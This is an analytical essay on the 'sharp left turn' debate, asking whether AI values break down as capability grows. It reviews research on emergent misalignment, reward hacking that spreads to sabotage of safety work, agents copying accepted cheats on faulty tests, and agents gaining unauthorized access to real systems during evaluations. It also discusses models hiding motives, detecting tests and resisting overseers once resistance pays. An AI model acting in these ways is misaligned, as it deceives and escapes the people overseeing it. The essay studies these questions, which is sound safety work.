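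The flat stretch in pretraining before 2026 may reveal more about the one-time harvest. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from one larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss figures don't measure this progress because they don't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). If Mowshowitz is right, models became much more capable while getting hardly any more out of human text.

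In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. On this view, the later stages might have drawn out abilities that pretraining had already provided rather than taught new ones. The loss data can't show which happened. The sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

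Scores on broader tests of ability also began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compares OpenAI and Anthropic on an index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. People have attributed Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, each company switched its models once to a faster way of learning, and they kept improving at the higher rate while people still chose what the models practiced on.

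## Whether general reasoning brings a threshold at which trained values change

Some defenders of the sharp left turn argument think the danger begins once an AI system can reason roughly as well as a person, because it can then think about its own goals and the people supervising it. Their view doesn't depend on where the system gets its abilities or how smoothly they grow.

### A level of ability

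Max H's complaint that Pope had refuted a different claim rested on an argument of this kind, which has four steps:

1. A system at or above the human level can reflect on itself, deceive people and have insights that nobody has had before.
2. A system that can do these things can get around safeguards that worked on weaker systems.
3. This is true however the system came by its abilities, and however gradually.
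4. No system has reached that level yet, so AI development can't already be past the turn.

The last step answers a remark in Pope's essay. Pope had written that AI developers have in a sense already taken the sharp left turn, since they don't waste computing power in the way that evolution wasted learning. If the turn depends on a level of ability, how efficiently developers use their computers has no bearing on whether it has happened. Soares gave some support to this reading in 2022, when he described the turn as coming when a system "slides into the 'AGI' capabilities well". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can.)

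Max H's example involves a small jump. A system spends a few hours reading papers on neuroscience, psychology and computer security, picks up a few key insights, and can then hide things from its developers. It could also study the alignment methods they used on it and find bugs in their implementation. Pope considered whether those methods might interfere with one another, but not what would happen if the system examined them.

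The third step seems right, and Pope's account of culture doesn't affect it. The second is only that a system could get around its safeguards, so the argument still needs a reason to think it would try to. The fourth is out of date, since the mathematical results of 2026 contain insights that nobody had before. Either AI has begun to enter the dangerous range, or mathematical insight isn't enough to put it there and defenders of the argument have to specify which abilities are.

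### An all-or-nothing ability

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He compares this to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Some very simple machines have this ability, and a machine that just misses it can never do some of the things they can.

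Ruthenis thinks the equivalent in a mind is the ability to form a model of any new subject and plan with it straight away. In the discussion under his post, he says that other animals have to taste an unfamiliar fruit to learn whether it is good, whereas a person who hears the rules of a new game can work out some decent tactics before playing it.

Ruthenis thought the language models of 2023 lacked this ability. If someone tells a model that vulpnftj = −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen a variable with that name. He attributes this to a ready-made method with a blank for the variable's name. He suspects that models have an enormous number of such methods, some of them very abstract, but that only training can add new ones.

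In a separate exchange, a critic put the cultural-overhang rebuttal to Ruthenis, who granted much of it. He agreed that AIs won't take a sharp left turn by slowly building up a culture, because people already give them the data that a culture would provide. But he thought human intelligence had also needed an advance in how brains work, and that AI had yet to make a similar advance. When it does, he argued, the new system will have the whole human record from the start and can skip the centuries that people spent compiling it. He expects this one-time gain to make the turn sharper.

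This is a better reply to Pope than insisting that culture didn't matter, but it depends on the missing advance being real, which he denied. In his view, a mouse's brain has the same main components as a human's on a smaller scale, and a person raised by animals would just be a smart animal.

Ruthenis doesn't expect a new general system to be immediately dangerous. Humans with modern-sized brains foraged for thousands of years before they built civilizations. The general part of an AI might similarly begin with little computing power, and older habits might often override it. In theory, developers could study the system while it was weak. But Ruthenis thinks that they would mostly be studying its old habits, which would still control nearly everything it did, and that their techniques would fail once the general part took over.

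He thinks this because he regards an AI's early trained values as reactions to particular kinds of thought. A reaction against harming people, for instance, is triggered when a plan resembles the harmful plans in training. If the system invents a new way of thinking about the world, it could form a harmful plan that doesn't trigger the reaction. The general part could also decide to get rid of the reaction, as people use exposure therapy to get rid of a phobia.

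Readers raised two good objections to the threshold. One pointed out that computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and that programmers have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without producing general intelligence. Ruthenis answered that the planning algorithm must be able to use any model the system comes up with. But his comparison with Turing-completeness suggests that crossing the threshold may not achieve much, since the simplest Turing-complete machines can run any program in principle but are useless for nearly all of them in practice. Another reader asked whether humans have the property. If they do, an AI that had only just acquired it might be no better at taking over the world than most people.

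The view is also hard to test on existing systems. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis agrees with critics that language models show no sign of a hidden schemer inside them. He takes this as evidence that they aren't capable of general intelligence, not that the worry is mistaken. This is consistent, but it means that a well-behaved language model can never count against his view. Each new thing that language models learn to do still weakens the view, because it leaves fewer tasks that require the general intelligence he thinks they lack.

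In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* (2026), Ruthenis called all of AI's mathematical results so far "conceptually stale", including one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that had a million-dollar prize attached. He described them as laborious constructions, such as counterexamples, that used known approaches. He wrote this before OpenAI's October batch, in which counterexamples were a minority, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His description no longer fits the record well, although the reuse of Sauer's trick supports it.

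People who believe in the threshold may still doubt that language models will cross it. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a 2025 forecast, gives a 10 percent probability to a sudden "awakening" in which language models become generally intelligent and some or all of the alignment tools break. It gives 5 percent to language models already being generally intelligent and improving smoothly, and 85 percent to their never becoming generally intelligent.

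### From hard problems to goals

Why would better reasoning disturb a system's values at all? Soares has an answer that doesn't require an all-or-nothing ability. He set it out in messages to Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky (2023), in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, published a summary that Soares had reviewed. The argument goes roughly like this:

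1. A system working on a hard problem gets to a point that its plan doesn't cover.
2. To decide what to do next, it asks what the work is for.
3. The answer is a larger goal, and it can ask the same question about that.
4. Eventually it reaches goals that are vague or conflict with one another, because training never spelled them out.
5. It decides what it really wants, and acts on that from then on.

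The first three steps are good research practice, but Soares argues that they are hard to separate from the last two. A researcher who asks how a project fits into their larger aims may end up changing those aims. He has in mind what happens when a thoughtful person says they always believed they cared about one thing but now see that they only cared about another, not a system that rewrites its own code.

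Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, describes how this might happen to an agent built on a language model. His imaginary agent, SuperClaude, is evaluating a product. After sorting the reviews into real and fake ones, it asks itself why it was doing that. It was comparing the product with others, because a user asked it to. Usually it would stop there and hand over the results, but Herd doubts that it would do so every time, since developers train agents to think carefully about subgoals and there is no clear line between a subgoal and a goal.

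If SuperClaude kept reasoning, it might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, in which case nothing would change, or that being harmless matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. Herd thinks nobody can predict this with much confidence, because researchers don't really understand what it means for a language model to have a goal.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* gave a more specific example. Developers ask an AI to work out how to make AI systems corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown, and it discovers that corrigibility as they defined it is impossible. An AI in the habit of asking "Why did I want X in the first place" will look for another way to get what it wanted. If its goal only roughly matches what the developers meant, the alternatives it finds are likely to be loopholes. The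 commenter gave this argument much less weight than Soares does. Soares seems to think that progress in research mostly depends on noticing that an approach is wrong and dropping it, while the commenter thought it depends more on finding the useful ideas among a vast number of possible ones.

None of this shows that reflection makes values worse. A system that valued both honesty and flattery might, on reflection, give up flattery. People sometimes become kinder by reflecting on how they live. A system can judge its values only by the values it already has, so the result of its reflection depends on what those are.

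Reflection can change behavior a lot even when the strongest value wins. Suppose an AI has followed orders in 55 percent of the cases where it had to choose between following orders and preventing harm. It notices the inconsistency and decides that orders always come first. It has kept the stronger of its two values, but it will now follow orders in the other 45 percent of such cases too. Developers who tested it before then would have seen a system that often refused harmful orders.

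Training might discourage an AI from changing its goals, because an agent that switches goals in the middle of a long task fails the task, and training then makes the switch less likely. Herd points out that this pressure fades once the agent stops switching in training, so it leaves only about as much resistance as the training tasks required. He also considers the more hopeful possibility that an agent that realizes its goals could drift has a reason to fix them in place, and might fix good ones. When he put such questions to Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, it came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. That was one session with one model, and an agent could lock in bad goals just as firmly.

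As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that directly tested what happens when models reason about their top-level goals. The closest, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen et al., 2024), tested whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly from a subgoal to the goal above it. His other evidence was anecdotal, such as reports that GPT-4o fairly often told users in long conversations that it was conscious and wanted to survive. Such cases show that what a model says about its goals can change over a conversation, but a model playing along with its user might say the same things.

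### An imitation of Alice

Karnofsky devised a hypothetical to test whether Soares's argument would apply even to a very cautious way of training an AI. Developers start with a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and assume that pretraining makes it capable of doing the work of the best alignment researchers. They then use a small amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten rounds, to get it to act exactly as one researcher, Alice, would. Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe.

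Soares expects the model to imitate Alice imperfectly. It first learns simple things about her, such as that her favorite color is blue, or that she moves on to another neuron in a network when she has finished studying one. Knowing these things doesn't help it predict what she does after she has decoded every neuron and has to work out how they fit together. To predict that, the model has to learn how people make progress in general, which includes reflecting on their goals, keeping their options open and removing obstacles. If it doesn't learn this, its version of Alice will act aimlessly, and might start decoding the first neuron again.

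The model can learn these general habits from almost anything people write, because people pursue goals all the time. It has much less evidence from which to learn Alice's decency. She doesn't murder people for their money, but someone secretly planning to conquer the world wouldn't either, because random murders would be a bad strategy. Decency and a secret plan predict the same behavior here, like the two goals in CoinRun. Soares therefore expects the model to become good at pursuing goals well before it has learned Alice's restraint firmly enough to retain it when thinking in unfamiliar ways. He was about 85 percent confident.

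Karnofsky's first main reply is that an AI doesn't need a perfect grasp of human values to avoid doing obviously terrible things, and a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach it to avoid them. His second is that research may need much less reflection than Soares believes. An AI could be "dumb in many ways", with no tendency to reexamine itself, and still do excellent work on alignment. Karnofsky thinks this second disagreement may matter more. If he came to share Soares's view of research, he would also find it much less plausible that the AI's restraint would last.

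Karnofsky also wasn't convinced by how Soares had arrived at 85 percent. Soares said he reached it by playing a kind of game against himself, in which one side proposes a way for the AI to go wrong and the other finds something in the training data that would have prevented it. Karnofsky had discussed related questions with several machine learning researchers and believed, though he wasn't very sure, that they understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. He came away thinking the danger was plausible but much less likely than Soares thought.

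A later reviewer of the discussion sided more with Soares. The reviewer argued that thinking about a difficult subject involves planning how to think about it, so even purely mental work takes some reflection. Working on alignment had itself led the reviewer to think a lot about values. The reviewer also made what seems a fair criticism of the premise, shared by Karnofsky and Soares, that a faithful copy of a person would be safe, arguing that plenty of people would do terrible things if they had unlimited power.

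Karnofsky suggested that Soares should become less worried if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 do really useful alignment research while still seeming silly in many other ways, and nothing terrible happens. Soares agreed that clear signals of this general kind could exist, but expected the two of them to disagree about which research was useful.

In 2026, models often did original mathematics with nobody steering them, which is some evidence that such work doesn't require an AI to rethink its aims. This comes close to meeting this test but doesn't quite do so, because success is already defined when a model is trying to prove a conjecture. The model may need to think hard about its methods, but it has little reason to ask what the work is for. Alignment researchers have to ask that constantly, since they don't agree on what a solution would look like.

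### Growing by degrees

Pope thinks "AGI" is just a name for what developers get when they train a sufficiently flexible network on data that covers a wide enough range of useful behavior. He rejects the idea that a core of general intelligence will become active inside a model and start making its own plans. In his view, a model's values, like its skills, come mostly from the data and much less from the training method. A model would then learn to reflect as it learns other skills, badly at first and then better, and developers would see its early attempts and could correct them.

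The human level also looks less like a single point than it did in 2023. AI systems prove theorems that no person could, while OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks in some categories of AI research. AI may pass people at one thing after another over a long period, rather than reach the human level on a particular day. Max H's three abilities could appear years apart, and each comes in degrees, since a model can be slightly deceptive or reflect on its goals a little.

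In *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit (2022) explains why this would help. If abilities grow gradually, there will be systems between the harmless and the dangerous ones, including some that try to deceive people and are bad at it, and developers can practice on those. Kulveit suggests testing a model on a set of deception tasks throughout training, on the grounds that it won't go from very bad at deception to unstoppable in a single step. Developers could also use a system of roughly their own ability to help align a slightly stronger one.

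One reader who disagreed with Ruthenis accepted that a mind's ability to understand any subject may be all-or-nothing. But he thought the underlying abilities would grow smoothly, so crossing that threshold needn't change much. He suspected that language models might already have crossed it.

Smooth growth can still lead to a sudden change in results, though. Another reader compared general intelligence to the sum of a geometric series. To give the comparison some content, suppose that each good idea a system has leads on average to r further ideas that are worth building on. The total number of ideas that come from the first one, including itself, is:

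1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the series sums to 2. At 0.8 it sums to 5, and at 0.9 to 10. When r reaches 1, the sum grows without limit. The system's judgment might improve only a little as r goes from 0.9 to 1, but once r reaches 1, the system no longer needs people to keep supplying new ideas.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes something similar for AI that improves AI. Each step is only a little faster than the last, so progress is not discontinuous, but if the growth rate rises quickly enough, people may not notice the difference. In practice, running out of experiments or computing power could bring r back below 1.

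### When resisting starts to pay

Danger can also appear suddenly while an AI's abilities grow steadily and its values don't change at all. Suppose that an AI values the result of obeying its developers at 60 points. If it resists and succeeds it gets 100, and if they catch it, it gets nothing. With a probability p of succeeding, resisting is worth:

100 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 100p

So the AI resists only when p, its chance of success, is above 0.6. If that chance rises by one percentage point a month, the AI will switch from always obeying at 59 percent to always resisting at 61 percent, even though its abilities improve no faster in those two months than in any others.

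This seems to be enough for Max H, whose argument needs only a dangerous level, not a jump. It also doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing ability, or on reflection changing anything. But the AI in this example had the wrong goal all along. If its goal had been to defer to its developers, it would have gained nothing by resisting at any value of p. The threshold therefore doesn't explain why alignment fails. Defenders need a separate reason to expect training to produce such goals, such as raters' mistakes or two goals that earn the same reward.

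They also need a reason why nobody would step in, the third claim Krakovna and colleagues identified. An AI that judged its chances perfectly would give no warning before they reached 60 percent, but real systems make mistakes. Suppose the true chance is still only 10 percent, but in one case out of 100 the AI wrongly believes it is above 60. Over 10,000 opportunities, it would resist about 100 times and its developers would catch it about 90 times. The developers would know something was wrong long before the AI was likely to win.

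Training the AI on the 90 failures might teach it not to resist, or it might teach it to resist only when its overseers are unlikely to notice. Karnofsky and Soares agreed about this danger. They expected training that mostly rewards impressive results to teach an AI to avoid whatever looks bad to its overseers when the overseers can do something about it.

Warnings are also useful only if there is time to act on them. A commenter on Kulveit's post described a hypothetical new algorithm that takes a system from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. The change would be continuous, but that would hardly help anyone. Kulveit answered that developers who were watching could still stop the training at around the human level. Another commenter replied that a misaligned system might pretend to have stopped improving around then. The first commenter expected people to waste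 the available time even if the change took two years.

The same commenter said that however slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could kill everyone if it tried. Earlier systems won't have had that option, and developers can't safely offer it in training, so nobody will have tested how a system that has it would choose. Kulveit replied that it might be possible to prevent any single AI from having that option, just as the economy can keep growing without anyone owning all of it. Defenses against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids and every other such threat would have to stay ahead of what the strongest AI could do, and the commenter doubted that all of them would.

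If an AI suddenly has far more options than it had in training, much depends on how it behaves then. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* considers an extreme case, in which developers tell AI agents to prevent a takeover by any means they choose. The agents could themselves take over and replace people with puppets that praise the agents' work. The essay argues that they would at least plausibly keep following instructions, even if their developers had used only today's ordinary methods.

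## What would count as evidence, and how trained values have held up so far

Soares expects AI systems to behave well until they become dangerous, which makes his hypothesis awkward to test. In a 2022 footnote, he has an imagined reader ask whether it is unfalsifiable. He replies that he wouldn't count it against the hypothesis if GPT models learned to answer moral questions as well as they answer any others, because he thought this would be little evidence either way about how hard alignment is. In another footnote, he predicted that AI systems would improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and that this would give people a false sense of security.

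Much of that improvement has happened, but Soares gets little credit for predicting it, because people who think alignment is going well predicted it too.

His list of things that could change his mind is vague about the most important detail, which is what levels of ability AI systems would have to pass without a turn. He says only that he hopes to know them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, but that evidence would come too late to be useful. He also admits that current skeptics will probably stay skeptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the early warning signs have already appeared. He calls this property of his view inconvenient, and it is, but the view could still be true.

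### The charge that the theory risks nothing

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They make the same complaint as Soares's imagined reader, at greater length. They ask for predictions about earlier systems, rather than an actual unfriendly superintelligence, as proof, and they call a theory of deep learning that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

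Meanwhile, they argue, evidence on the other side keeps accumulating. Millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training, and developers keep giving it new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Although it could be hiding its motives, nobody should believe that without a specific reason, just as nobody should believe without one that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

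The comparison with the coworker overstates what a chatbot's friendliness shows. We know a great deal about what people are generally like, and nobody has spent months rewarding the coworker for seeming friendly. Developers do train a chatbot this way, so it would talk in a friendly way whether training had changed its goals or only the way it talks. Its friendliness is therefore weak evidence about its goals, but Barnett and colleagues are right that this gives no reason to believe it has hidden motives.

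The forum user S.K. answered their essay almost line by line. S.K. points out that no known AI model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model with the goal of taking over would gain nothing by trying and would behave well for now. S.K. adds that the leading models can probably detect when somebody is testing them.

Defenders usually answer that the turn lies ahead, and that we can't learn what happens there from systems that haven't reached it. But defenders who say this can't also cite bad behavior in today's models as evidence for the theory, and some do. As Barnett and colleagues note, the online appendix to the book lists cases such as blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and encouraging users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what their theory predicts. If so, the theory does make predictions about today's models, and good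 behavior must count against it at least slightly.

Probability theory requires this. Suppose someone gives the theory a probability of 0.3, and thinks a certain kind of misbehavior has a 20 percent chance of appearing in current models if the theory is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. Then:

P(theory | misbehavior) = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.63

P(theory | no misbehavior) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

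With these invented numbers, a defender could reasonably update a lot on a bad case and only a little on a good one, because the bad case was unlikely on either view. But the defender can't ignore the good case. A long run of models without the misbehavior would keep lowering the probability, though each model would lower it less if the models are closely related.

Barnett and colleagues discount the bad cases because, they say, all of them are human failings, not alien ones. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. S.K. doubts that this would be much comfort even if it were true, since an AI that had human drives could be as hard to align as it would have been to stop Germans from taking up Nazism.

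### Results that would favor one side

A useful test puts a model in a setting that its training didn't cover but where it is still competent. If it fails at everything there, the test only shows that it lacks the ability. The model also has to have shown the trained behavior beforehand, because otherwise the test can't show that the behavior was lost. The CoinRun agent met both conditions, but it was tiny, and the sharp left turn is about what happens as systems become more capable. So we would also want to compare weaker and stronger models that had similar training in how to behave.

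Four kinds of observation would separate the two sides:

1. **What fails first in an unfamiliar setting.** Defenders expect skilled work in pursuit of something the developers trained against. Critics such as Millidge expect models to blunder while still trying to do what people asked.
2. **How this changes with ability.** If the defenders are right, stronger models should at some point break their rules in new settings more often than weaker ones do, given the same training. If the critics are right, they should keep their rules better.
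3. **What happens to a model that keeps learning by itself.** It could make discoveries for months and remain cooperative, or it could become less cooperative as it became more able.
4. **What a model does with a real chance to escape control**, when it knows that the chance is real.

Byrnes made the most definite forecast about continued learning in an early 2026 interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating people in pretraining, so they pick up people's ordinary decency along with their skills. Training on verifiable rewards instead reinforces whatever produced the right result, which he thinks tends to make a system ruthless.

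So far, Byrnes regards such training as a thin layer. He mentions a paper which found that a thousand attempts without it usually include the right answer that a model trained this way gives on its first try. Picking out one attempt in a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. By his estimate, pretraining does the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of such choices. (He warns that he doesn't work at an AI company and that its methods may be ahead of published research.)

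But a model that invented new fields of knowledge would have nobody to imitate, so it would need some other rule for which changes to its weights to keep. Byrnes expects the model to grow more and more ruthless if it keeps whatever led to good results, and to get dumber if it uses a different rule. On this view, developers would have to choose between ability and alignment.

This forecast is falsifiable. It would be wrong if a language model rewrote its own weights for a year, became far more capable and still deferred to its developers. Nobody has built such a model yet, and developers can't safely give a model a real chance to escape, so almost all the evidence to date is about the first two items on the list.

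### When narrow training spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a set of questions chosen to bring out this behavior, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. They also trained a version on similar code in which the user had asked for the security holes for a class. That version didn't become misaligned in the same way, which suggests that the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

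Anthropic found something similar in November 2025 while studying reward hacking, which occurs in ordinary training when a model gets a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

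Defenders can cite much of this evidence. A small amount of training undid good behavior that had taken far more training to produce, while the model's skills survived. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model standard safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some of its work as an agent. This looks much like the patches in Soares's story about OpenMind. Developers who tested only the conversations would have thought they had fixed the misbehavior.

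The spread is harder for the defenders to explain. Soares describes good behavior as a set of separate restraints with nothing holding them together. If that were right, teaching a model to write insecure code should have damaged its behavior around code but not its views on slavery. Instead, its values shifted together, as though the model had one connected idea of a decent assistant and training had pushed it away from that idea. Training in the other direction might spread just as far. Millidge's claim that models absorb a general concept of good behavior from human writing predicts something like this.

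MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a simple remedy that supports this reading. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior didn't appear. Rewarding the same actions had a different effect once they no longer implied that the model was breaking a rule.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the damage from narrow training as broad but uneven across questions. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before the training, and from this they could predict something about how well aligned its answers would be afterward. Where the misalignment appears therefore depends partly on what the model was already like. They also tried different learning schedules, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well but led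 to better behavior elsewhere, and didn't find a strong example.

Neither of the 2025 experiments shows a sharp left turn, because training changed the models' values without making the models much more able. Failures like CoinRun's, where a system ignores what its developers meant, seem a little less likely for models with a rich concept of good conduct, but a different danger seems more likely. If values change together, one badly designed task in an otherwise careful training run could shift all of them, and developers who train on millions of automatically graded tasks are bound to include some bad ones.

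### What a teammate's cheat does

A model's behavior can change without retraining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, keeping every model's weights fixed. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could pass that test only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem.

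Seven percent of agents running on the model GPT-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of one another's work. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated wrote original code to do it, so they hadn't lost any skill.

Defenders expect this pattern in an unfamiliar setting, where agents stay competent but abandon a rule. But this change of setting was unusual, because the record could be read as permission. Vaid tested this by giving lone agents one extra sentence, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. These agents had no one else's cheating to copy, and 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents had two signals about what their overseers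 wanted, the written rule and what was accepted, and many followed what was accepted.

Permission can't fully explain the cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so nearly every agent saw the cheat marked as rejected, but 59 of 172 still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents also learned a method from the record, since every honest solution failed the faulty test and only the cheat passed.

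The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem, but only within the same conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent, close to the baseline. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, yet all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The trained values seem to have stayed the same, while whether the agents acted on them depended on the situation.

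The tendency to copy an accepted cheat does not consistently rise or fall with model ability. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, the oldest of three OpenAI models in this comparison, from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid points out that another group found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting or on how each company trained each model.

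Zero cheats in 84 cases is a good result, but it leaves room for a small failure rate. If Claude cheated 3.5 percent of the time, it would still get through 84 cases without cheating about once in 20 tries:

(1 − 0.035)⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05

Only a much larger trial could distinguish a model that never cheats from one that cheats once in a hundred tasks. The difference would matter to a company running millions of tasks a day. Vaid also used a single type of task and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in real use.

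### Agents that left their evaluations

Some failures have happened outside experiments designed to study failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

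If that is right, the agents were trying to pass, as their training had presumably taught them to, rather than pursuing an alien goal that had lain dormant until they became capable enough. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They also recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. A defender of the sharp left turn will say that this is exactly how a goal overrides a restraint. Critics will reply that people have known about reward hacking for years, and that OpenAI caught this case and can now train against it.

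Which side is right depends on motives, which are hard to establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions, but METR later found otherwise. According to the same article, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them to learn what drove the behavior and how training and deployment led to it. Those answers would help resolve this dispute more than a count of incidents would.

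Whether an incident is evidence that trained values failed can depend on what the model believed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed the servers were simulated, attacking them doesn't necessarily show that it had given up a value against attacking real ones.

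Anthropic seems to have been drawn to that explanation at first. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that it wrote to Congress blaming the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals, a letter it later walked back. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also mentions a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions. A mistaken connection can't explain that incident, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

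The willingness to do harm for a narrow task fits the defenders' account well, but the motivated reasoning fits it badly. OpenMind's system lost its restraints and kept its training against wishful thinking, whereas here the habit of clear thinking failed too. A false belief may have been convenient because it let the model finish its task, and a more able system might reason better. But at models' current level of ability, accuracy and restraint can evidently fail together.

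These incidents also appear to be rare. After finding the fourth, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The search was substantial, but it covered only one type of misconduct, and an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had overlooked the set containing the fourth incident.

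Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies.

### The agent that stops when the job is done

Most of the time, though, AI systems do what people ask. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing the problems in the next version, rather than by solving alignment in theory.

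Part of this improvement comes from greater ability. GPT-1 couldn't have followed a complicated instruction whatever its values, and a model that understands a request better will comply with it better even if its values stay the same. But ability can't explain all of the improvement, because a more able model is also better at finding loopholes. If values had been slipping as ability grew, users should have noticed their requests going wrong in cleverer ways. They sometimes have, but they have mostly noticed models becoming more useful, and in Vaid's experiments one of the newest models was also the most scrupulous.

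Shapira interviewed Byrnes because of an experience like this. He has written software since he was ten and believes AI will probably end badly. By early 2026 he had largely stopped reading his own code, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could do in half an hour what used to take him a weekend. It then reported back and waited for its next instruction.

He had once expected that any AI able to do a hard task would be hard to stop, and that even asking one for a cup of coffee might set it to work on the whole universe. He told Byrnes that he was losing this part of his worldview, and called the change slight but significant. This is only one man's impression of one product, but he changed his mind in a direction he didn't favor and could say which of his expectations had failed, which most people on either side have not done.

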